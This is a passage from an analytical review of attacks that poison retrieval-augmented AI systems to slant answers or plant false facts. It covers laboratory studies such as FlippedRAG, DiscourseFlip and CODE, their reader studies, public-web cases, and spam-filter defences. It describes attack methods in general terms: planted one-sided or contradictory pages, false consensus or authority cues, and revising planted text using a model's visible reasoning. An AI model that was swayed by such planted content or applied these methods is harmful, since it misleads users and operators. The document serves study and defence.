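| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.67 | −0.62 |

Sui and colleagues state that all the earlier attacks failed to produce negative answers, but this is true only of GPT-4o. They also gave the earlier attacks a borrowed instruction, while CtrlRAG used its own. When they gave GPT-4o the instructions without retrieval, the borrowed one produced a score of +0.17 and CtrlRAG's produced −0.26. Much of CtrlRAG's lead on GPT-4o may therefore come from the wording of its instruction.

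The paper does not report how the answers scored without an attack, so the size of the shift is unknown. The breakdown by subject is at most suggestive. Questions about religion produced some of the most negative answers, with scores from −0.54 to −0.89. The paper concludes that all the models responded negatively on sensitive subjects, but Claude 3.5 scored +0.05 on politics.

It is doubtful whether this is cognitive manipulation of the model. The questions, which the paper calls subjective, include "Who is Supergirl?", and a model can give a hostile answer to that without changing how it weighs evidence. It may have just followed an instruction about style. A sentiment score also would not show whether an emotional appeal, such as the earlier story of one shop's ruin, had outweighed better evidence. The tone may also affect the reader, which is a separate question.

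### Wasted reasoning as a boundary case

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, describe an attack that makes a model reason at wasteful length without changing its answer. The planted passage contains claims that look plausible separately but cannot be reconciled, and a reasoning model may go back over them many times. They tested the attack on 400 questions with numerical answers, 200 from each of two datasets, with one planted passage per question, which the retriever always selected. The table gives the results for the first dataset.

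| Model | Reasoning tokens per question | Increase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 | 21 times | 50% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 | 7 times | 57% → 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 | 25 times | 54% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 | 10 times | 50% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 | 8 times | 72% → 81% |

Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy as unaffected, but it rose for every model on both datasets. This is probably because one of the conflicting claims in each passage contained the reference value, so the attack also supplied a hint. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can reason over contradictory text for 20 times as long and still answer equally well. Part of the length may come from the system's instructions, which were to work through the retrieved documents and then check the answer against the model's own knowledge.

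CODE falls outside the definition of cognitive manipulation used here, although it changes how the model reaches its answer. The attacker is trying to waste the operator's money and the user's time, not to change the weight of any evidence or the certainty of the conclusion. The same kind of passage would count as cognitive manipulation if it made the model discount a sound traffic count or report that the evidence was too confused to judge. CODE's measurements cover only length and accuracy, so they cannot rule out that this also happened.

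### Does stronger reasoning protect?

A model that compares its sources before answering should be harder to mislead, and some evidence supports this. The instruction to ignore other documents was half as effective on the reasoning version of Qwen2.5. False claims of consensus reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy less than DeepSeek-V3's on all four preference datasets, and R1 also lost less accuracy on factual questions when an authority backed the wrong answer. Wang, Lou and colleagues write that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to consensus, but their own figures contradict this. In the 2025 experiment on imitated reasoning, Song and colleagues compared reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Every attack was less effective on larger models, but this is an effect of size and reveals little about the effect of reasoning itself.

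Other results suggest that reasoning can help an attacker. False authority did more damage to R1-70b than to Llama 3.3, the non-reasoning model it is based on. Wang, Lou and colleagues also found that reasoning models became more likely to choose the second of two options when a phrase that sounds like someone pausing to think was inserted between them, even though the phrase contains no information about either option. CODE depends on the model's tendency to recheck its work. AdversarialCoT uses the model's reasoning as feedback, which is available only if the system displays it. When the model rejects a planted document, the reasoning indicates which evidence it preferred, and the attacker revises the document to answer that evidence.

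These findings are compatible if the benefit depends on what the model can check. A crude instruction is suspicious, and a false claim about a well-known fact conflicts with what the model learned in training. An obscure claim with its own supporting argument is harder to check. Contested questions would also be difficult, since the model has no correct answer against which to test a proposed weighing. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied how much the model already knew while keeping the document the same. The newest models named here date from late 2025, and only CODE used them.

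Written reasoning can also give an operator a false impression of a model's independence. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes cases where a model began with correct reasoning, encountered a claim of authority or consensus, expressed doubt about its own memory, and deferred to the claim. Training on examples of independent reasoning did not necessarily help. In some cases the trained model said that popular opinion should not influence it, but did not analyze the problem and still gave the wrong answer.

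## What slanted answers do to readers' opinions

The experiments described so far measured what models write, but an attacker who wants to influence people also needs those answers to affect readers. Suppose the car-park company has slanted the answer that the resident reads about the congestion charge. Her opinion may shift from mildly in favour to mildly against, or she may still support the charge but be less confident that it would clear the roads. She may also fail to notice that anyone influenced the answer. Readers can notice a slant and still be swayed by it, or miss it and be unaffected because they made up their minds years ago, so a study has to measure opinion, confidence and awareness of the slant separately.

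Three of the papers on opinion attacks, all from the Wuhan teams, include a study with people.

| Study | Participants | Topics | Opinion rated | Confidence rated | Noticing tested | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | 54, in two groups | 3 | After reading | No | No | Yes |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 54 students, in two groups | 2 | After reading | No | No | None reported |
| DiscourseFlip | 81 students, in three groups | 2 | Before and after | No | Yes, in a separate group | None reported |

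None of the three studies measured confidence directly. They all used a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. People who grow surer of a view may choose a more extreme number, but researchers cannot tell from the scale whether an opinion is surer or stronger.

### Where FlippedRAG's 20 per cent comes from

Chen and colleagues built a simple question-answering service. One group of 27 people used it before the researchers attacked its corpus, and another 27 used it afterwards. The participants did not know the purpose in advance and could not talk to one another. After using the service, everyone rated three topics from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

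| Topic | Attacker's side | Clean answers | Manipulated answers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | for | 4.88 (1.25) | 5.55 (1.05) | 0.67 | 0.04 to 1.30 |
| Corporate income tax | against | 3.59 (1.30) | 2.70 (1.13) | 0.89 | 0.22 to 1.56 |
| Medical aid in dying | against | 4.70 (1.85) | 2.66 (1.66) | 2.04 | 1.08 to 3.00 |

Chen and colleagues claim a 20 per cent shift in "user cognition" without showing the calculation, but these differences reproduce it:

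average difference = (0.67 + 0.89 + 2.04) / 3 = 1.20

share of the scale = 1.20 / (7 − 1) = 20 per cent

The 20 per cent figure is the difference between the two groups' average ratings as a share of the scale, not the share of readers who changed their minds. It is the average of three shifts of 11, 15 and 34 per cent. The largest was for medical aid in dying, and without it the average falls to 13 per cent.

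On the first two topics, people who read clean answers already leaned, on average, towards the attacker's side of the midpoint (4), and the manipulated answers favoured the same side. The averages for readers of clean and manipulated answers fell on opposite sides of the midpoint only for medical aid in dying.

That large difference is also hard to interpret, because participants did not rate the topics before using the service. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the participants into two groups but do not describe random assignment. Views on assisted dying often depend on religion or on a relative's last months, and the ratings varied most on this topic. Chance would very rarely produce a gap of two points if the assignment was random, but otherwise the groups may have disagreed from the start.

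Chen and colleagues report that all three differences are significant at the 5 per cent level. The published averages imply p-values of about 0.04 for genetically modified organisms, 0.01 for corporate tax and less than 0.001 for medical aid in dying. Running three tests raises the chance of a false positive, and a common correction for this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, which the result on genetically modified organisms would not meet.

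### Topic-FlipRAG and a shift of one step

For Topic-FlipRAG, Gong and colleagues recruited 54 college students, 29 men and 25 women, and again split them into two groups of 27. Each student went through three rounds of questions and answers on each topic and then gave a rating, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

The attack slanted answers in favour of people becoming vegetarian. Students' average rating was 0.61 after reading manipulated answers and 0.45 after clean ones. The attack slanted answers against humans colonising space, where the averages were 0.59 and 0.76. The claim that opinions shifted by more than 16 per cent comes from these gaps of 0.16 and 0.17, each about one step on the original seven-point scale. The students who read manipulated answers about space still supported colonisation on average, though less strongly.

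Gong and colleagues do not report whether the gaps are statistically significant. If ratings varied about as much as in the FlippedRAG study, both gaps probably are. The more serious problem is again that the groups may have differed beforehand. Three extra committed vegetarians in one group of 27 would raise its average by about 0.06, more than a third of the gap.

### DiscourseFlip and opinions before and after

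The DiscourseFlip study has a better design. Gong and colleagues randomly assigned 81 college students to three conditions, and the published percentages are consistent with 27 students in each. The topics were Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. Group A used a clean system and Group B used a manipulated one. Both groups rated each topic, went through four rounds of questions and answers about it, and rated it again.

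In Group B, 14 of 27 people (51.85 per cent) moved towards the attacker's side. The average shift was 22.57 per cent for Biden and 23.72 per cent for James. Gong and colleagues describe opinions in Group A as largely stable, but they report no test of the difference between the groups.

It is unclear whom these averages cover. If they include everyone in Group B, the half who moved towards the attacker's view must have moved at least 2.7 steps on average, out of a possible six. If they cover only those people, the average for the whole group is about 12 per cent, or less if others moved away. The averages may also be changes relative to the first rating, since neither figure matches a whole number of steps divided among 27 people.

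The size of the shift also depends on which answers the students read. In the main experiments with Llama 3.1 and the BGE retriever, DiscourseFlip changed 21 to 28 per cent of the answers to political questions and 38 to 47 per cent of those about sport. A student who asked four of these questions at random would read about one changed answer on Biden and fewer than two on James. It would be surprising if one slanted answer moved opinions by nearly a quarter of the scale. The students may have received questions on which the attack was known to work, or the system may have been easier to manipulate than in the main experiments.

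The study is therefore better evidence of how slanted answers affect the people who read them than of how an attack affects everyone who asks. Estimating the effect on everyone also requires knowing what share of answers the attack changes. The same applies to the FlippedRAG study, for which Chen and colleagues chose three topics and do not report how one-sided the answers were.

### Did the readers notice?

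Students in Group C used the same manipulated system as Group B. Instead of giving their own opinions, they judged whether the answers presented information normally or showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people, assuming a group of 27.

| Judgement | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated, and named the attacker's target | 22.22% (6) | 7.41% (2) |
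| Manipulated, but named another person or issue | 51.86% (14) | 40.73% (11) |
| Normal | 25.93% (7) | 51.85% (14) |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the manipulation is "largely imperceptible to users" because the last two rows combined average just over 85 per cent across the two topics. But that figure includes students who suspected manipulation and failed to identify its target. Of the 27 students, 20 thought the answers about Biden were manipulated, and 13 thought the answers about James were.

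Naming something else was not necessarily a mistake either, because DiscourseFlip slants answers to neighbouring questions. If a resident read a slanted answer about bus fares and said that someone was manipulating what she read about buses, she would be right about that answer, even if she did not guess that the company's real concern was the congestion charge.

These figures still do not show that the students could detect manipulation, because nobody in the study judged clean answers for it. Detection requires a difference between two rates:

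detection = share suspicious of manipulated answers − share suspicious of clean answers

For Biden, 74 per cent of students suspected the manipulated answers. They detected the manipulation well if only 10 per cent would also have suspected clean answers, but could barely tell the two apart if 70 per cent would have. Suspicion may have been high regardless, because the task told students to look for manipulation and Biden is a divisive politician. Ordinary readers aren't told to look for it and would probably suspect less.

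The study also cannot show whether the students whose opinions changed were the ones who failed to notice the manipulation, because different students did the two tasks. Asking Group B about manipulation after the second rating would have measured both outcomes in the same students without affecting their ratings.

### Small groups and obliging participants

With 27 people in each group and ratings that vary as they did in the FlippedRAG study, a difference has to reach about 0.7 points, or 12 per cent of the scale, to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 5 per cent, a study of this size would usually miss it, and any significant result it did find would exaggerate the effect. Detecting a 5 per cent shift reliably would take roughly 300 people per group.

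The small number of topics limits the results as much as the small number of participants. The three studies cover seven topics, all chosen by the researchers, and the effects differed by a factor of three within FlippedRAG alone. More participants would give a more precise estimate for Joe Biden or vegetarianism, but would not show how slanted answers affect opinions on a local question such as a congestion charge.

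How much the participants cared about the topics also matters. The FlippedRAG study had ethical approval from Wuhan University. If the researchers recruited students in Wuhan, few may have had firm views about an American politician or an American basketball player, and weakly held opinions are presumably easier to change. Shopkeepers who expect to lose trade from a congestion charge would be harder to persuade about it.

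Some participants may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. The papers on FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG state that participants did not know the purpose of the study, which reduces this risk. But a person asked to rate vegetarianism just after reading several answers in favour of it can easily guess the purpose. The risk is greater in the DiscourseFlip study because students rated the same topics twice. A participant may also have treated the second rating as a question about what the system had said. None of the three papers reports asking participants afterwards what they thought the researchers were testing.

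The papers do not mention preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the researchers tried other topics, measures or exclusions first. Nothing specific suggests that they did, but the result on genetically modified organisms is so close to the threshold that a small change in the analysis could reverse it.

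In all three studies, participants gave their ratings soon after reading the answers and were not followed up later, so the shift could fade within a day or last for months. Following people up also raises an ethical problem. Chen and colleagues told everyone about the attack at the end of the session and offered to show them the original answers, so a later rating would measure what remained after the correction. To measure how long the effect lasts without a correction, researchers would have to delay that explanation and leave people misled in the meantime. An ethics committee might accept this for space colonisation but perhaps not for medical aid in dying.

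### Changed opinions and distorted reasoning

A reader may reason soundly from one-sided facts, so a changed opinion alone does not show cognitive manipulation. Researchers could check for manipulation by showing readers the missing evidence afterwards. Suppose the resident has read only about lost trade, and then receives the transport office's traffic counts. If she returns to roughly the opinion of someone who read everything from the start, the slanted answer had only left her without some of the facts. If she dismisses the counts because the earlier answer led her to distrust the office, it changed how she weighs evidence. Asking her to rate the credibility of each source, and her certainty before and after, would help distinguish the two cases.

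### Biased search rankings

Concern about this kind of influence predates RAG. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson introduced the term "search engine manipulation effect" in their 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*. They ran experiments with undecided voters in the United States and India, varying the order of search results about candidates, and reported that biased rankings could shift voting preferences by 20 per cent or more.

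This figure measures something different from the similar ones in the RAG studies. Epstein and Robertson calculated the growth in the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate. If 40 out of 100 people prefer that candidate before searching and 48 do afterwards, the number has grown by 20 per cent, although only 8 more people in 100 prefer the candidate. In FlippedRAG, 20 per cent is a distance on a rating scale, so the matching numbers alone are not evidence that one result confirms the other.

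The participants in these experiments were also undecided, and a voter in a real campaign hears from many sources besides one search engine, so it is risky to predict an election result from the experiments. They are still relevant to RAG because they suggest that ranking can affect opinions even when every page remains available.

Readers have less opportunity to correct for the ranking with a RAG system than with a page of search results. On a results page, the resident can scroll past the car-park company's site and open the transport office's. A RAG system gives her a single text that already combines the sources. She may trust that text more than a list of links because it reads like a considered summary, or less because she knows that a model wrote it. To find out which format changes opinions more, an experiment would have to give some people the ranked pages and others an answer written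 from the top few, with the same slant in both.

### A model that is trying to persuade

The evidence that models can change opinions is much stronger when persuasion is their task. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers, who talk to strangers on behalf of causes. The 19 canvassers came from a British firm and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations. AI changed attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 7.5). The canvassers changed them by 6.9 points, so the effect of AI was about 12.8 points.

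AI also changed behaviour more than canvassers did. Compared with a control condition, AI raised donations to charity by an estimated 16.6 to 26.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval), while canvassers raised them by 6.6. None of the studies of manipulated RAG measured what readers did after giving their opinion.

However, a persuading model is instructed to persuade, and it can adapt each argument to what the person has just said. If the resident objects that her bus is always late, it can talk about buses. A RAG system under attack that retrieves the car-park company's pages has no instruction to turn her against the charge. It answers her question, and the slant comes from documents the company wrote in advance, without knowing anything about her. The model may also drop their most persuasive passages or add an objection from its training.

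Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people to rate their conversation partner on seven ways of encouraging donations. Two of these provide information, one about the issue and the other about what a donation achieves. This information would remain in a retrieved document and in a summary of it. Other methods rely more on conversation, such as leading someone from a small commitment to a larger one or helping them plan when to act. A planted page can also contain emotional appeals, but a model may leave them out when it summarises the page.

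The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven measures. These scores don't establish which of the seven led to the donations, since people who found the conversation convincing may have rated it highly on everything. If the donations were largely due to the information provided, the results are more relevant to RAG than if they were mainly due to the back-and-forth of conversation.

Slanted answers could be more effective than open persuasion because readers don't expect to be persuaded. Someone who realises that her conversation partner wants a donation has a reason to be on guard, whereas the resident who asks a search system about the congestion charge thinks she is looking something up. The attack exploits that expectation, and the model has no hidden aim of its own that its answers could reveal.

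This might help explain why the three RAG studies report shifts of about 16 to 24 per cent, when AI that was trying to persuade moved attitudes by about 13 points. The comparison is rough, because the measures may differ. But it would be surprising if a model that merely passes on slanted documents changed opinions more than one that argues with each person. Small groups, unfamiliar topics and participants who guessed the purpose are simpler explanations, and the RAG studies cannot rule out any of them.

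## What has been observed on the public web

Researchers in a laboratory can ask a system the same question with and without the planted documents. On the public web, only the company that runs the system could make this comparison, and everyone else sees only the answers. Many people testing public systems have therefore planted pages about something invented, such as a contest that never took place. If an assistant then describes the contest, the description almost certainly came from the planted page.

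### A hot-dog contest that never happened

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website, which gets little traffic. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says he had received a tip that a single blog post could change what AI tools tell people. The article ranked him first, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), he also invented some of the other contestants, and the rest were colleagues who had agreed to appear. The article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

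This was factual fabrication. Although the title suggests an opinion about who is best, the article is based on contest results, and anyone could check whether the contest took place.

The subject made the attack easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's figures show practically no searches for the subject. Germain's page probably had no competitors for a place in the top-k, and the models had learned nothing in training that contradicted it. By contrast, a question about a congestion charge would retrieve pages from the council, newspapers and campaigners on both sides. One article on one subject also doesn't provide a success rate to compare with the laboratory figures.

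In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg in Sweden and her team invented a skin condition, "bixonimania", and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed. Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were discussing the condition as if it were real, Tangermann reports in Futurism. This is again a false fact, but users did not always have to ask about it by name. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT might have mentioned bixonimania to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Plenty of genuine pages cover those symptoms, so a lack of competing sources does not fully explain the case. The fake studies may have reached the models through a web search or through training data, and only the first would be an attack on retrieval.

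### Supplements, pensions and a deodorant

Germain also looked for people who were already using the method. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that the BBC found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance. Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian account of the investigation, adds that the planted material dismissed health problems associated with the supplements. In a quote in ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation*, Germain refers to "biased answers".

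"Biased" is ambiguous here. The source page could lie about a supplement's side effects, leave them out, or mention them in a reassuring tone, and the seller gains in each case if the answer plays them down. The cases probably mix commercial promotion with false or selected facts. They are closer to slanted opinion than the hot-dog article is, but whether a supplement causes harm is still a medical question.

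Reporters went looking for these cases, so the cases show that the practice exists but not how common it is. Dnes.bg reports that experts believe it happens on a large scale. Ticong names two experts, Lily Ray and Harpreet Chatha, who both run search optimisation consultancies. They know the trade well, but they also have services to sell to companies worried about the practice.

Promotion does not require false statements. Liao Chenxi, a marketing scholar quoted by CUHK Business School, describes brands that covertly publish lists of the ten best products in a market and give their own the most attention. Each entry in such a list could be accurate, but the reader does not know who wrote it, which matters when distinguishing promotion from manipulation.

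The most detailed commercial test used a product that does not exist. On 2 July 2026 Deana Burke, a marketer, bought a web address for $11.25 and in about an hour built a three-page site for an invented deodorant brand, Morrowen. She added one launch post on a newsletter platform, published no fake reviews and then left everything alone for 30 days. it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* gives the results, about three weeks after the launch:

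| System and questions | Answers that named Morrowen |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with web search, narrow questions about skin irritation from certain ingredients | 4 of 4, always in first place |
| ChatGPT, general questions such as which deodorant is best | 0 of 13 |
| ChatGPT without web search | none |
| Claude and Gemini | none |

In one answer, the invented brand ranked above a real brand backed by clinical studies. The result without web search indicates that ChatGPT got the name from retrieved pages, not from training. The difference between narrow and general questions is consistent with competition from other pages being important, since established brands have pages for "best deodorant" but few have one for a particular reaction to a particular ingredient.

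The numbers are small. Dataiads, a vendor's blog, notes that the four answers came from only two questions. Even if the four were independent, they would be compatible with a true rate as low as 40 per cent, and 0 of 13 with one as high as 25 per cent. Marketplace, which covered the case in October 2026, calls Burke a researcher, but this was one marketer's experiment, not an academic study. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that other models also recommended the brand, which contradicts both more detailed accounts.

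No single deodorant is right for everyone with irritated skin, so a recommendation resembles an opinion. But recommending a product nobody can buy is a mistake, so this case combines promotion with a false fact. If an existing brand used the same method, there would be only promotion, and an outsider would find it much harder to tell whether the brand's page had changed the answer or the product deserved the recommendation.

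According to ConsumerAffairs, the marketing agency Fractl placed a made-up company beside five legitimate competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the made-up company in 94 to 100 per cent of runs, which suggests why getting retrieved matters so much. On the live web, the company would first have had to appear in the search results, which Burke's brand failed to do for the general questions.

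### Fraud

An Oregon man and an accomplice allegedly defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million. The FBI says that poisoned AI Overviews helped him pass as a professional American-football player (Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). Such false information helps a fraudster because a victim who checks his story finds what looks like independent confirmation.

Android Authority relays findings that fake shops cloned from real retailers appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, including copies of the shoe seller Russell & Bromley. The company stopped trading as an independent business after it went into administration in January 2026, but shoppers kept looking for its website, and fraudsters set up fake versions. Nobody has shown that the fraudsters wrote these pages with AI systems in mind. They may only have wanted to deceive shoppers, and ChatGPT may have found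 the pages the same way it finds other web pages.

Podqi, a brand-protection firm, examined 6,795 shopping answers from three assistants. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* reports that nearly 9 per cent referred to a risky site: 15 per cent for Perplexity, 8 for ChatGPT and 4 for Gemini. The assistants recommended the site in 57 per cent of those cases, or about 5 per cent of all answers. "Risky" covers inactive sites as well as fraudulent ones, and of the 718 web addresses that Podqi flagged, 367 were inactive and 351 fraudulent. The rate was highest, at 16 per cent, for questions about international deliveries and shops in particular countries. Some of the supposed regional shops were for brands that have no official shop there. The right answer in those cases was that no such shop existed, but few web pages state this.

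A false website can mislead a search system even if its owner never meant it to. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes how Google's AI answers drew on the fictional website of a real company while he was finishing an investigation for ProPublica. He thought for a while that he had missed something major. The phone numbers listed online for the supposedly multinational oil-storage business also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a gynaecologist's office. Most people who read an AI answer don't have the professional reasons he had to ring such numbers.

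### Google's rule against manipulating AI answers

In March 2025 Google defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or to manipulate its search systems "in order to rank highly". The current definition also covers techniques for getting content featured prominently, and Google gives "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. In the 15 May 2026 entry of its *Latest documentation updates*, Google described this as a clarification to make clear that the policies apply to all of Google Search. A spokesperson quoted by Dnes.bg also said that Google had long applied its spam policies and protections to its AI features.

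The text of the rule became broader, but Google may well have enforced it this way all along, which outsiders cannot check. The March 2025 wording did not clearly cover someone whose page influences an AI answer without ranking highly. Such pages probably exist. An audit by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, summarised in WashU (2026), found that 29.8 per cent of the domains cited by AI Overviews were absent from the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

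Several of the policy's older prohibitions apply to methods used in the laboratory attacks. Google forbids hidden text, unnatural strings of keywords, and networks of sites meant to hide that one publisher produced many pages. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from search results.

A single page of accurate, one-sided argument breaks none of these rules. Google's separate policy on third-party content lists columns and opinion pieces among the things it accepts. This is reasonable, because a ban on one-sided pages would remove the residents' group's case for the congestion charge as well as the car-park company's case against it. If the company spread its argument over forty disguised sites, it would break the rules because of the number and disguise of the sites, regardless of the argument's slant.

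The rule also applies only to Google Search, so it does not protect ChatGPT's users. India TV reports that researchers have seen chatbots add warnings and skip some questionable sites, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on their defences. Dnes.bg reports that when Google's change became public in May, there was evidence that people were still using the same techniques on Google.

### The Pravda network and gaps in the sources

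The Moscow-based Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, publishes so much pro-Kremlin material that it fills search results and the web pages collected for AI companies. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how ten leading chatbots handled the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time, according to The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025), and seven of the ten cited the network's articles as sources.

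The network uses false statements, presumably to change opinions about Russia and its opponents, but NewsGuard measured only the false statements. The 33 per cent figure also applies to questions about the network's own claims, so it is not the share of all answers about Russia that contain propaganda.

One explanation for the result is sheer volume. Another is that chatbots cite such sites mainly where they find little else, in what researchers call a data void. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, argues that propaganda exploits such gaps. Suppose a network publishes 20 pages about a claim and the system retrieves five documents, with every relevant page equally likely to be among them. The expected number of the network's pages is

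- with 200 other pages on the claim: 5 × 20/220 ≈ 0.5
- with 2 other pages on the claim: 5 × 20/22 ≈ 4.5

The network puts the same effort into both cases. Reputable outlets often ignore an obscure false claim until it spreads, so a test built from a propaganda network's claims may consist mostly of questions like the second. To measure the effect of volume alone, a researcher would have to include claims that many other sites had already examined.

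Differences between languages offer some indirect evidence. In 2026 NewsGuard put ten false pro-China claims to 11 chatbots in Mandarin and English, using three styles of question, and concluded that people who ask in Mandarin are much more likely to receive such claims. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the heavy influence of Chinese state-sponsored content on Mandarin websites. Euronews (2025) cites a finding by the newspaper *Les Echos* that the French company Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58 per cent of the time in English and 31 per cent in French. French politics is presumably covered better in French, so both results are what one would expect if the supply of reliable pages mattered. However, neither comparison rules out the possibility that models reason less well or behave more cautiously in one language than in another.

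NewsGuard's scores also need care because they count a chatbot as failing whether it repeats a false claim or declines to debunk it. The broader failure rate fell from 49 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later, but NewsGuard explains that the chatbots had stopped refusing to answer, so all of the 35 per cent were false answers. Refusals also account for most of the gap that *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports between Chinese chatbots (53 per cent) and Western ones (24 per cent). A refusal to discuss Taiwan, for example, withholds information from the user without repeating a planted claim.

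### How little of this concerns stance

The table sorts the cases by the kind of influence and by what connects the answers to the planted pages.

| Case | Kind of influence | Link between pages and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog ranking | False fact | The contest was invented |
| Bixonimania | False fact | The disease was invented |
| Supplements and retirement finance | Promotion mixed with false or selected facts | The BBC's investigation |
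| Deodorant | Promotion and false fact | The brand was invented, and never appeared without web search |
| Football player | False fact, for fraud | The FBI's allegation |
| Cloned shops | False fact, for fraud | The shops appeared in answers; deliberate poisoning is only suspected |
| Pravda network | False facts with a political aim | Chatbots cited the network's articles |

The link between a page and an answer is clearest when someone made up the subject, because no answer could have mentioned Morrowen before Burke's site existed. The cause is harder to identify on contested questions. An assistant might lean against a congestion charge because of the car-park company's pages, because of its training, or because most published writing about such charges is hostile. This difficulty helps explain why the public evidence consists mostly of cases involving false facts, and we can infer little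 from it about how often people try to slant opinions. Search consultants told the BBC that manipulated answers could shape people's politics, but India TV's account of this includes no example.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a Washington University audit, is much broader than any of these tests. It examines when overviews appear, how good their sources are, whether their claims match those sources, and what happens to publishers' income, but it does not examine stance. The researchers ran 55,393 searches on trending topics between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 13.7 per cent produced an overview. The cited domains had higher average credibility scores than the ordinary results for the same searches. About 11 per cent of 98,020 checkable claims lacked support in the cited pages or contradicted them, an average of between one and two such claims per overview.

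A slanted overview could pass both checks, since credible sources and accurate claims do not rule out a one-sided selection.

In the audit, only 7.5 per cent of political searches on Google produced an overview, compared with 39.9 per cent of searches about science. But nearly 65 per cent of searches phrased as questions produced one, compared with 9.5 per cent of the rest. A search such as "should the city adopt a congestion charge?" is political, which makes an overview less likely, but it is also phrased as a question, which makes one more likely. The average overview cited about eight sources, while many of the laboratory systems passed only three to six documents to their models, so a single planted page might have less influence on an overview.

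Auditors could start before a referendum or an election, ask public systems the same contested questions every day, and have people label the stance of each answer without knowing its date. If the answers to one question shifted soon after a batch of new pages appeared, and answers to similar questions did not, the pages would be a plausible cause. The auditors would still have to find out whether the pages came from a disguised campaign or from people newly interested in the subject.

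## How defences built against false facts perform

An operator can add defences to a RAG system at every stage between the corpus and the answer. Researchers developed most of these defences against false facts. Each relies on a signal that distinguishes planted documents, such as repeated keywords or disagreement with other documents, so it can work against a slanted document only if that document also has that signal.

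### Spam and keyword filters

Search engines have long had to deal with pages that repeat popular search terms to raise their rank. Chen and colleagues tested a filter built to catch such pages. It computes a spam score using TF-IDF, a standard weighting that scores a word highly if it is frequent in one document and rare elsewhere, and flags documents that score above a threshold. The table shows the share of documents flagged. The plain one-sided documents are the machine-written background texts described earlier, with nothing added to raise their rank.

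| Threshold | Clean | Plain one-sided | FlippedRAG | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 67.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 9.0% | 88.8% |
| 0.20 | 7.2% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 98.0% |
| 0.15 | 21.7% | 27.9% | 51.5% | 99.2% |
| 0.10 | 41.6% | 57.4% | 76.7% | 100.0% |

PoisonedRAG's documents contain the user's whole question, so the filter catches almost all of them at a threshold of 0.20. Chen and colleagues write that the rates for FlippedRAG differ minimally from those for clean text, but in their own figures the filter flags FlippedRAG's documents 3.4 times as often as clean ones at 0.20 and about eight times as often at 0.30.

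The filter would still give little protection. Suppose FlippedRAG has altered five of the 30 relevant passages on a topic. At a threshold of 0.20, the filter removes on average 1.2 of those five and 1.8 of the 25 clean ones. That leaves 3.8 altered passages, enough to fill all three places in the top-k, and the attacker can make up for the removals by altering a third more documents. In a corpus of 500,000 documents, the same threshold would flag about 36,000 clean ones.

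Keyword density, the share of a document's words that also occur in the question, averages 4.4 per cent in clean documents, 6.4 per cent in FlippedRAG's and 18.4 per cent in PoisonedRAG's. Chen and colleagues cite advice that 3 to 8 per cent is appropriate for a web page, so a filter based on that range would pass most of FlippedRAG's documents. A stricter filter might only lead the attacker to publish plain one-sided articles, which the spam filter flags little more often than clean text and which shifted 37 to 40 per cent of the answers in the earlier experiment.

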